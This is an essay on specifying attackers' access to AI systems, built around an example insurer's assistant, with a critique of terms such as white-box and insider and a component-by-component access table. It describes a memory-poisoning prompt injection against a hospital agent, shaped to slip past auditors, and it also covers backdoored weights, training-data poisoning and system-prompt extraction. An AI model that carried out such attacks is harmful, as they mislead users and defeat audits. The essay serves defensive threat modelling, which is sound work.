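Most attacks in the comparison targeted undefended models, and only one paper in it tested defended models on ImageNet. The results may not apply to language models, which the survey does not cover.

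The ordering is also confined to information. The thief with the upload-only password learns nothing from the weights file and would rank below a customer who sees labels. To include writing, one could use the access matrix and rank attacker *B* at least as high as attacker *A* if

*A*(*c*) ⊆ *B*(*c*) for every component *c*

This test is stricter and leaves more attackers unranked. The customer, the thief and the contractor in the first section's table can each do something the other two cannot, so none of them ranks above another. Even with only five components and only read and write access, there are 4<sup>5</sup> = 1,024 possible rows, too many for three colours to distinguish.

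### Three meanings of "direct"

"Direct access" often means access without an interface. Salem and colleagues use the phrase this way when they give a white-box attacker "full direct access to the target model". A customer of the insurer has no direct access in this sense, because everything goes through the website.

In "direct prompt injection", "direct" means only that the instructions arrive in a user message. A customer who types a malicious instruction into the chat therefore carries out a direct injection without direct access to the model.

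For a document store or a memory, "direct" usually means the attacker changes the store without going through the agent. An intruder who adds an entry to the insurer's memory database has direct write access to the memory. But if the entry contains an instruction, the attack is also an indirect prompt injection, because the assistant receives the instruction when it later retrieves the entry.

The words "direct" and "internal" can make an accurate statement misleading. Sunil and colleagues, in their study of a hospital agent, assume an attacker with "no direct read/write access to internal memory". This is true, since the attacker can only send messages, but the agent then writes the attacker's false claim into the memory that all the staff share.

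The attacker repeated the request, each time with less of the suspicious instruction, so that the last entry was short and plausible enough to be hard for an auditor to spot. The attacker's wording also influenced when the entry would be retrieved, because the agent searched its memory by counting the single-character changes needed to turn one text into another. A question worded like the planted entry was therefore more likely to retrieve it.

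In the notation of the access matrix, *A*(memory) = ∅, but the memory belongs to the write closure *W*<sup>∗</sup>. It may also belong to the read closure *R*<sup>∗</sup>, because the attacker's questions bring colleagues' saved exchanges into the context and a reply could reveal something from them. Sunil et al. did not test this.

They mention the missing privileges to show how little the attack requires. They consider it more threatening than attacks that need access to the store because any user could attempt it. Someone who saw only the quoted phrase, perhaps in a summary for managers, could easily conclude instead that users cannot affect the memory.

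### Four meanings of "internal"

An "internal" attacker can mean an employee or anyone who has got inside the company's network. An employee in the insurer's marketing department may have no way to reach the model, while a stranger with an engineer's password can reach whatever the engineer can.

*Threat Assessment in Machine Learning based Systems* (Tidjon and Khomh, 2022) describes an exercise in which Microsoft's own staff attacked the company's Azure machine-learning service. The staff used valid accounts to enter the internal network, where they found the model file and training data. They used these files to prepare misleading inputs, which they submitted to the online service through an exposed interface. Tidjon and Khomh classify the attack as white-box and include poisoning among its effects, but none of the steps they describe changes the training data or the model. As described,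 the attack needed only read access to those files and query access to the service.

"Internal" can also refer to a model's activations, the numbers that its layers compute while processing a particular input. Anyone with the weights can calculate the activations for any input. Someone with only the activations generally can't work out the weights, so a company could let an outside auditor see activations for chosen inputs and still withhold the weights. Both the auditor and an engineer who has the weights might say they have access to the model's "internals".

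An internal system is one the company does not offer to the public. If the insurer had a second assistant that only its claims handlers could use, customers could not query it, but they could still write to its context if a handler asked it to summarise emails they had sent.

Tidjon and Khomh define insider threats as coming from the internal system, usually through a trusted person such as an employee, and outsider threats as coming from a remote system. A thief who logs in from another country with an employee's password is hard to classify, because the thief's identity and location suggest an outsider but the thief has an insider's access.

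### White-box as "internal access"

Tidjon and Khomh also use "internal" in their definition of a white-box attacker, who may have "an internal access to some ML assets" of the victim, such as the model or the training data. Foundjem, Tidjon and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Framework for Threat Mitigation and Resilience in AI–Based Systems*, repeat the definition almost word for word. Both papers express it with a function *AC*, which gives an attacker's level of access to an asset *a*:

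*AC*(*a*, attacker) ∈ {read, write} for every *a* in *Ã*

Here *Ã* is a subset of the victim's assets. It can contain a single asset, and the attacker can have only read access or only write access to it. A contractor who can only read one file of old chats satisfies the formula, and so does the thief who can overwrite the insurer's weights but cannot read them.

Tidjon and Khomh name three kinds of asset when they define black-box attackers: the model, the code that runs it and the datasets. If an attacker's access to each can be "none", "read" or "write", there are 3<sup>3</sup> = 27 combinations. Only the combination with "none" for all three is black-box. The other 26 all satisfy the formula for white-box, although one lets the attacker copy everything but change nothing, and another lets the attacker change everything but read nothing.

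Foundjem and colleagues add a grey-box attacker, whose access to some asset is "partial". This could mean knowing the architecture or having some of the training data. One of their examples is a former contractor who can use the public interface and remembers part of the design. The company can cancel the contractor's account, but the contractor will still know that part of the design.

A table of typical attackers elsewhere in the same paper includes a "white-box insider" who has access to the full code repository and pipeline and can reach every class of asset. "White-box" therefore covers anything from access to one readable file to access to the whole system. A reader who applied the formula would count far more people as white-box attackers than one who relied on the table.

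### Insiders defined by their access

A company can avoid some of this confusion by defining insiders according to what they can reach. Anthropic did so in version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect in May 2025 and set out the safeguards its models would need as they became more capable. One level, the ASL-3 Security Standard, required strong protection against most attackers trying to steal model weights. It included "internal employees" among these attackers, but a footnote limited this to "basic insider risk".

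The footnote defined a basic insider as one without persistent or time-limited access to "systems that process model weights". A "sophisticated" insider had persistent access to such systems or could request time-limited access. The standard did not cover sophisticated insiders or insiders working for a foreign state.

In this definition, "sophisticated" refers to an insider's access, not their skill. A careless engineer who could request an hour's access would be a sophisticated insider, while an expert hacker in the sales department would be a basic one. Anyone who read only the list of attackers might have assumed that the standard covered both. According to Anthropic's history of the policy, the previous version explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", so the change to one footnote excluded a much larger group.

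A company can in principle count its insiders if it defines them by access, but the definition leaves some cases unclear. Anthropic had announced plans in 2024 to give its researchers tools "without direct access to model weights". Such a tool may run on a system that processes the weights, and it is unclear whether using the tool counts as access to that system. It is also unclear whether a cloud provider's technician counts as an insider. The standard had a separate requirement for models that run on other companies' computers.

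The definition also does not distinguish permanent access from access on request. Anthropic planned to replace permanent, high-privilege access to weights with temporary access that another employee would have to approve. This makes theft harder, but anyone who could request access would still count as a sophisticated insider, whom the standard does not cover.

Anthropic replaced this version with a complete rewrite in February 2026, so the footnote is best read as an example of how to define a group of attackers and of what such a definition can miss.

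### When a short label is enough

Short labels save time, and they cause little trouble when everyone is discussing the same fixed model and the author has defined the terms once. The usual case for white-box testing, that it shows the worst case, rests on the fact that an attacker with more information can always ignore some of it. If *S*(*a*) is the success rate of attack *a*, and 𝒜(*O*) is the set of attacks that are possible with information *O*, then *O*<sub>1</sub> ⊏ *O*<sub>2</sub> implies

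max *S*(*a*) over 𝒜(*O*<sub>1</sub>) ≤ max *S*(*a*) over 𝒜(*O*<sub>2</sub>)

A model that resists every white-box attack will therefore also resist every black-box attack, if the attackers are otherwise equal. But this conclusion requires resistance to all possible white-box attacks, and a test includes only some of them.

Tramèr and colleagues found a case where this matters. They studied two image classifiers that had been through adversarial training, in which a model learns from images designed to fool it. They compared a quick attack that used the target's own weights with the same attack prepared on a different model:

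| Target | Error rate using the target's weights | Highest error rate using another model |
|---|---|---|
| Inception v4, ordinary training | 60.2% | 39.2% |
| Inception v3, adversarial training | 26.6% | 36.3% |
| Inception ResNet v2, adversarial training | 21.4% | 31.0% |

Using the weights made the attack more effective against the ordinary model, as expected, but less effective against the two models with adversarial training. That training had made the models' gradients a poor guide to which changes would fool them, a problem that Goodfellow calls gradient masking. An attacker with the weights could still have trained another model and used that instead, so the white-box attacker was not really weaker. But a developer who ran only the attack based on the target's weights would have overestimated the model's security. Tramèr and colleagues also made the white-box attack considerably stronger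 by adding a small random change to the image before calculating the gradient.

White-box testing also shows the worst case only for the abilities it gives the attacker. If the attacker in a test can read the weights but not change them, the result does not apply to an attacker who can replace the deployed copy or plant examples in the training set. A white-box test of the insurer's language model alone would not show whether a customer can poison its memory.

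Planning only for the worst case can also lead developers to overlook cheaper defences. A limit on queries is useless against someone who has a copy of the weights, but it may stop most customers who try to misuse the assistant. Tramèr and colleagues consider white-box security the ideal, but black-box security a reasonable and more achievable goal for deployed models.

The appropriate label can also change while the model stays the same. Tramèr and colleagues' best model won the first round of a 2017 competition in which other teams had to attack it without seeing its weights. They then published the model, so anyone could attack it with full knowledge of the weights.

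Many attackers could fit each vague sentence in the table below. The precise version describes one of them, using the insurer as the example:

| Vague sentence | Precise version |
|---|---|
| "The attacker has black-box access." | A customer can send the assistant 3,000 messages a month and sees only the filtered text of its replies. The customer knows which base model the company uses. The company adds some of the messages to its training set every month. |
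| "The attacker has white-box access." | An auditor can read the deployed weights and the training code, and can run a private copy without limit. The auditor cannot read customers' chats or change any file on the company's servers. |
| "The attacker has no direct access to the memory." | A customer cannot open the memory database, but the assistant saves entries based on the customer's messages and uploads. It uses these entries only in that customer's later conversations. |
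| "The attacker has internal access." | A thief with an engineer's password can log in from anywhere and overwrite the deployed weights. The thief cannot download the weights, or open the training set or the logs. |
| "The threat model covers insiders." | The threat model covers employees who can neither read nor replace the deployed weights and cannot request permission to do so. It excludes the engineers who can, and the cloud provider's staff. |

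## Specifying an attacker's access component by component

Even a precise sentence about an attacker covers only the components its author thought of. The sentence about the auditor in the last table mentions read access to the deployed weights and the training code but not the refund tool, so a reader cannot tell whether the auditor is unable to reach the tool or nobody checked. A table with an entry for every component removes that doubt. Published schemes for describing attackers supply most of the headings this table needs, but none would be enough on its own for the insurer.

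### What the published schemes cover

Suppose the insurer hires a contractor to check the quality of its service by reading the assistant's logs. The contractor does not label training data and has no other access. Vassilev and colleagues list six capabilities for attackers of predictive systems and four for attackers of generative ones, but none describes this contractor's access. The generative list includes "resource control", the ability to change documents or web pages that a model will read at run time, but not the ability just to read them. They note that reading data, code or weights can be crucial to stronger attacks, but they count reading as knowledge, on the scale from black-box to white-box, which has no separate entries for components.

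Apruzzese, Andreolini and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Realistic Adversarial Attacks against Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, do separate reading from writing, though only for training data. They study detectors that watch a company's network traffic for intruders, and they describe an attacker's "power" over five elements:

- Training data: read access, write access or none.
- Feature set, meaning the measurements that the detector uses: full, partial or no knowledge.
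- Detection model: full, partial or no knowledge.
- Oracle, meaning feedback from the detector: unlimited, limited or none.
- Manipulation depth: whether the attacker changes real traffic or the numbers that the detector computes from it.

They leave out write access to the model because an attacker who controlled the detector could reach any goal by simpler means. This makes sense for a detector that only raises alarms, but not for the insurer, where a thief might replace the weights with a backdoored version because everything else would keep working normally.

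The oracle element is useful because an attacker cannot always see what a model does. An intrusion detector, for example, sends its alerts to security staff. Apruzzese and colleagues identify three other ways an intruder can learn about them: noticing which connections an automatic system blocks, getting into the detector's logs or console, and buying the same commercial product to test in private. Similarly, a fraudster at the insurer may never see the damage classifier's label but still finds out, perhaps two weeks later, whether the company paid.

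Duddu and colleagues describe an attacker's interaction with the model in more detail in their seven-part threat model. They distinguish between one query, a fixed number of queries and an unlimited number, and they record whether the attacker adapts each query to earlier answers. They assume by default that the attacker knows the defences. Their threat model has no separate entry for what the attacker can write, which follows from the attacker's role. None of their eight roles fits a person who supplies documents for retrieval or reads logs.

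Natanzi and Tang's ten-item reporting checklist includes documents, memory and tools. The first two items are the boundary of the system under test and the attacker's capability, such as write access to a document collection or control of a tool's output. Two others are the asset that needs protection and the criterion for a successful attack, without which nobody can test a claim that a system is secure. The accompanying list of attackers is less exact. Its "insider or operator" category covers privileged access to logs, prompts, data stores, model versions or deployment settings, so it groups someone who can only read a log with someone who can replace the model.

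MITRE, a US non-profit organisation, maintains *ATLAS* (2020), a catalogue of attackers' tactics and techniques. Its strengths are describing the route to a component and the order of events. In its July 2026 release, the tactic "AI Model Access" ranges from full knowledge of a model's internals to access to the physical place where a sensor collects data, which is too broad to describe any one attacker. Neighbouring tactics split an intrusion into stages, including getting a first foothold, gaining higher permissions and moving on to other systems, such as the store of trained models or the training pipeline. A company can use the catalogue to find kinds of access it has forgotten, but not to determine what a particular attacker is unable to do, because it lists only things that attackers do.

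Security teams rate flaws in ordinary software with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). Its "attack vector" field records whether an attacker can attack over the internet, must be on a neighbouring network, needs access to the computer itself, or has to touch the hardware. Its "privileges required" field is set to none, low or high. *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?* (Nagaraja and Bahsi, 2026) applies these fields to a hospital assistant, along with two others that record how complex the attack is and whether a victim must do something. These fields do not identify which component the attacker reaches, but they do separate a flaw that any stranger can exploit online from one that requires an administrator's account. The lists made for machine learning mostly omit that difference.

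The table applies each scheme to the contractor who reads the insurer's logs:

| Scheme | Description of the contractor | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Vassilev and colleagues | No capability, and some knowledge | Which component the contractor reads |
| Apruzzese and colleagues | Feedback through logs, no access to training data | The private contents of customers' chats |
| Duddu and colleagues | Observes only, cannot query, sees some outputs | That the outputs come from logs that also feed training |
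| Natanzi and Tang | Insider with privileged access | Which of five kinds of access |
| MITRE | Could use the technique "Discover AI Model Outputs" | Everything the contractor cannot do |
| CVSS | Comes in over a network with low privileges | The component |

### A procedure

The following steps combine the useful parts of these schemes with the distinction between reading, writing and querying:

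1. List the components and the data flows between them. Include flows that depend on people as well as those that programs carry out.
2. Name each attacker by role, for example "customer" or "document supplier". Add an attacker for each password or key whose theft would matter.
3. For every attacker and component, enter "read", "write", "query" or "none". Enter "unknown" if nobody has checked, and leave no cell blank.
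4. For each entry other than "none", add the route, extent, timing, feedback and persistence.
5. Compute derived access by following the data flows.
6. For each limit, including each "none", record the assumption behind it and who or what enforces it.

One person can have several roles. Natanzi and Tang describe an attacker who starts as an ordinary user, plants text on a public web page, waits for the assistant to retrieve it, and then uses the assistant's behaviour to gain further access. A supplier can also become a customer by buying an insurance policy. The company should combine the entries for roles that one person can easily hold at once.

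The route should have its own entry because the controls on it differ from those on what the attacker does afterwards. Nagaraja and Bahsi divide each attack into preconditions, such as a hijacked session, and execution, such as a malicious prompt. Stronger login checks make the precondition harder to meet, and prompt filters make the execution harder. If two routes lead to the same access, the table should list both, since blocking only one leaves the attacker's abilities unchanged.

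Extent covers how much of a component the attacker can reach and at what point in the processing. An intruder who wants a connection to look longer has to build delays into a program, because they cannot directly increase the duration recorded in the detector's data. Similarly, a fraudster can edit a photograph but not the numbers the classifier receives after the company's software has resized it, so they cannot use an attack that works only on those numbers.

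Timing covers when the attacker can act and when the action takes effect. Persistence covers how long the access and its consequences last. MITRE uses "persistence" for an attacker's efforts to keep access through restarts and password changes, which can involve leaving poisoned data or an altered model behind. An attacker also still has any information they read after their account is cancelled.

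### The insurer's access table

The table shows three attackers' access to the insurer's assistant. The customer has an ordinary account, the supplier is an outside firm that writes policy documents, and the contractor reads the logs. Brackets mark derived access, which follows from the data flows described earlier, assuming monthly retraining is switched on.

| Component | Customer | Document supplier | Log contractor |
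|---|---|---|---|
| Training set | None (derived: read, write) | None (derived: write) | None (derived: read) |
| Training code and base model | None (derived: read) | None | None (derived: read) |
| Deployed weights | None (derived: read, write) | None (derived: write) | None (derived: read) |
| System prompt | None (derived: read) | None | None (derived: read) |
| Policy documents | None (derived: read) | Read and write, own documents | None (derived: read) |
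| Customers' uploads | Write, own files (derived: read) | None | None (derived: read) |
| Customers' memories | None (derived: read, write) | None (derived: write) | None (derived: read) |
| Running assistant and its replies | Query (derived: read, write) | None (derived: write) | None (derived: read) |
| Refund requests | None (derived: read, write) | None (derived: write) | None (derived: read) |
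| Refund tool's code and output filter | None (derived: read) | None | None (derived: read) |
| Logs | None (derived: read, write) | None (derived: write) | Read |

The supplier cannot query the assistant and may not know that it exists, yet has derived write access to the same six components as the customer. The supplier can also influence customers sooner, because a policy document can enter any customer's context as soon as the assistant retrieves it, whereas a customer's messages can affect other customers only through retraining.

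The contractor, by contrast, can read the logs directly, has derived read access to every other component, and cannot write to any component. As before, the derived entries are upper bounds, because the logs contain replies word for word but only a little information about the weights.

Three of the four direct entries need the details in the next table. The fourth, the customer's queries, is limited to 3,000 messages a month and returns only the filtered text of the replies.

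| | Customer's uploads | Supplier's policy documents | Contractor's logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Route | Own account on the website | Delivery folder that a program copies into the store each night | Company account |
| Extent | Can add files but not change or delete them | Can add and replace own documents | All customers' chats from the past 90 days |
| Timing | At any time, even during a chat | Takes effect the next morning | One day after each chat |
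| Feedback | Replies to that customer | None | Replies to every customer |
| Persistence | Until the claim closes | Until the next version | As long as the contractor keeps notes |
| Enforced by | Upload page and storage permissions | Copying program, and an employee who reads new documents | Database permissions, and a contract that forbids copying |

The limits in the last row differ greatly in strength. The database can block the contractor from viewing a chat that is 91 days old. The contract only gives the company grounds to sue after someone copies a chat. The employee who reads new policy documents may catch a strange instruction but miss a changed figure in a long clause.

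### One claim and one changed cell

Suppose the company claims that the contractor, acting alone, cannot affect what the assistant tells any customer. The table supports this claim because the contractor cannot write to any component, and so has no component through which to influence the others, however they connect. The claim also assumes that nobody rewrites the system prompt based on the contractor's quality reports, and this assumption needs to be recorded. If staff did so, the reports would be a component the contractor could write to.

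Now suppose the company asks the contractor to remove customers' names from the logs. The contractor's entry under the logs changes from "read" to "read and write", and every other direct entry stays the same. A path now leads from the contractor through the logs, the training set and the weights to every customer's answers, so the table no longer supports the claim. The contractor would also have more control than a customer who tries to poison the model, because the contractor can edit a reply in the log, while the customer has to get the assistant to produce a bad one.

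The extent of the new access affects how practical the attack is. Under the earlier estimates for sampling and filtering, 20,000 edited entries would put about 1,000 poisoned examples into the training set, the upper end of what the fine-tuning attacks needed. A contractor editing 200 entries a day by hand would need 100 working days, while one who could run a program on the logs might finish in an afternoon.

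The company could make the claim true again in several ways. It could have the contractor remove names from a separate copy that never feeds the training set. It could use a program to compare each edited entry with the original and reject any change other than the removal of a name. It could also stop retraining on its logs. The two CVSS fields would not reveal the problem, because the contractor uses the same account over the same network before and after the change.

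### What companies say outsiders can reach

Filling in such a table for someone else's system means guessing how much access companies usually give. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023) surveyed people who work on AI systems in industry about this in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*. Between April and July 2023, 271 people took part, of whom 201 answered every question. The researchers recruited unpaid participants through social media, online communities and personal contacts, and more than three quarters worked for companies headquartered in North America or Europe.

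Four questions asked whether third parties could reach the training data, send queries, obtain the model's weights or see its outputs:

| What third parties could reach | Share of all respondents |
|---|---|
| Queries and outputs | 32.8% |
| Nothing | 25.1% |
| Queries only | 7.4% |
| Everything except the weights | 2.6% |
| Everything except the training data | 1.8% |
| Everything | 1.8% |
| Incomplete answers | 25.1% |

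Of the 203 people who answered all four questions, about 44% allowed queries and outputs, a third allowed nothing, 2.5% allowed everything, and the rest allowed rarer combinations. The survey treated a company's clients separately from third parties, so these figures may understate what a paying customer can do.

Direct and derived access differed clearly for training data. Of all respondents, 71.6% said third parties could not access it, and only 6.6% said anyone could. Yet about 42% of those who kept their training data closed had taken at least some of it from public sources, and 10% had taken more than three quarters from such sources. An outsider may be able to alter public data before the company collects it.

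Grosse and colleagues conclude that all six kinds of attack in their study have realistic targets, but that researchers are often "too generous" to the attacker. Thirteen of 16 papers on poisoning assumed that the attacker could change 10% to 30% of the training data. Fewer than 11% of respondents got 10% to 30% of their data from public sources. More companies got either a smaller share or a much larger one from those sources.

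Query limits showed a similar pattern. Of 40 papers on copying a model, 25 needed between 100 and 100,000 queries, but only about 12% of respondents set a limit in that range. Most allowed no queries, fewer than 100, or an unlimited number. An attack that needs 1,000 queries also works on a system with no limit, so the mismatch is less serious than it appears. About 24% of respondents allowed at least 1,000 queries.

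The survey measured only the access that companies permitted, not what attackers gain by theft or through bugs. It is from 2023 and left out people who said they worked only with services such as ChatGPT. Its four access questions do not cover document stores, memories or tools, so it offers little guidance for those rows of the insurer's table.

### Realistic access and the worst case

Grosse et al. and Apruzzese et al. want threat models to start from the access attackers are likely to have. A company's budget is limited, so money spent defending against an all-knowing attacker can't be spent on stopping the ordinary fraudster who uses the website. Apruzzese et al. consider the most realistic attacker of an intrusion detector to be one who changes real traffic, knows some of the features, gets no feedback and cannot reach the training data. They also worry that continued studies of all-powerful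 attackers could lead companies to abandon detectors that work well in practice.

The case for assuming the worst about an attacker is that little can be proved about the security of these systems. Vassilev and colleagues point out that the widely used learning algorithms have no security proofs of the kind some cryptography has, and that people adopt most defences because they appear to work. If a defence has faced only attackers who know little, nobody can say how it will hold up against one who knows more. Secrets also tend to get out, for instance when an engineer changes jobs or a company publishes a paper, and cannot be taken back. Duddu and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the defences, which is the usual practice in computer security.

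Judgements about what is realistic can also be wrong. Apruzzese and colleagues considered it unfeasible to poison a detector through its regular retraining without read access to the training data, because the attacker could not be sure that the company would use the planted examples. That makes the attack unreliable, but it may still be worth trying if it takes little effort. The spammers who sent millions of emails to mislead Gmail's filter presumably never saw its training set.

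The literal worst case is useless because no security claim would hold against an attacker who can read, write and query every component. Even people who run white-box tests therefore set some limits on access. In practice, they have to decide which cells of the table to fill in generously.

It seems sensible to assume that an attacker can read and know a great deal, but to assume limits on what they can write only where the company enforces and checks those limits. A leak is permanent and may go unnoticed, whereas a company can revoke write access, compare files with trusted copies and often undo a change. The distinction is imperfect, since some changes also go unnoticed and retraining can spread their effects, but it avoids assuming either full access or none.

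The ordering of attackers from the previous section helps with uncertain cells. A security claim that holds against one attacker also holds against an otherwise equal attacker with less access. Someone arguing that a system is secure should therefore treat "unknown" as full access, while someone arguing that an attack is practical should treat it as "none". The survey's complaint about researchers who give attackers too much access applies to the second kind of argument. A paper that claims a practical attack has to justify each ability it gives the attacker, but a paper that tests a defence can assume these abilities without justification.

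A company can also start from the realistic table and add one ability at a time, such as the contractor's permission to edit logs. This shows which limits a claim depends on without assuming that they all fail at once. In the contractor's case, the insurer would learn that write access to the logs is dangerous only while it retrains on them, but that write access to the policy documents is dangerous whether or not it retrains.

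### Size, precision and age

The insurer's table has 33 cells for three attackers, and a large company might have hundreds of components and dozens of roles. However, only the four cells that contain direct access need a route, an extent and the other details. Components can share a row if every attacker has the same access to them and they have the same data flows. Training code and the base model share a row here, but they would need separate rows if the base model's developer were added to the list of attackers.

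Software can do much of the remaining work, so people have to enter only the direct access and the data flows. For example, Bitton and colleagues extended MulVAL, which works out possible attack paths from a description of a network, to include machine-learning components. The results may also be simpler than the input. Nagaraja and Bahsi found in their study of the hospital assistant that many threats converged on a few main paths and shared weak points, where one control could block several attacks.

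The criticism of false precision fits severity scores better than it fits the table. Bitton and colleagues derive severity scores for attacks from security experts' rankings. Nagaraja and Bahsi assign CVSS scores to each step of an attack, using their own assumptions where no recorded vulnerability fits. They cite Bahar and Wazan's finding that CVSS scores vary too little to distinguish individual attacks on language models, and respond by scoring whole paths. Combining uncertain scores along a path can widen the range of results, but it does not make the original scores better founded.

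Natanzi and Tang avoid numbers by writing risk as

*R* = *f*(*E*, *F*, *I*, *D*, *O*)

where the letters stand for exposure, the feasibility of the attack, its impact, the maturity of the defences, and observability, meaning how well the company could reconstruct an incident. They do not specify *f*, so the formula works as a list of things to consider and cannot rank two systems. An entry in an access table is a more modest statement. Either the contractor can edit a log entry or not, and an employee can find out by logging in with the contractor's permissions and trying. A table full of confident entries that nobody has tested would still be misleading, which is why "unknown" has to be an acceptable answer.

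Tables go out of date, as do catalogues with full-time editors. MITRE added the poisoning of document stores to its catalogue in March 2025 and movement between AI systems in October 2025. In the July 2026 release, one entry still rates the extraction of system prompts as only "feasible" while another rates it as "demonstrated", although Serpa and colleagues had extracted a secret from the prompts of hundreds of models. An insurer's own table could become wrong as soon as the insurer adds a tool or changes a supplier.

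Each cell in the access table should have a date and an owner, and software can regularly compare the entries with the permissions in force. This comparison will not find stolen passwords or unknown bugs, so the entries for attackers who steal access need a separate review. Some changes also happen outside the company. Natanzi and Tang advise researchers to report a model's version and the date of each test, because providers may change a closed model without announcing it.

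Updates take much less work when every claim is linked to the cells and assumptions that support it. The claim about the contractor, for example, depends on the contractor having no write access and on how staff use the quality reports. If an administrator gives the contractor permission to edit the logs, the company can see at once that it needs to recheck this claim but not those that do not involve the contractor.
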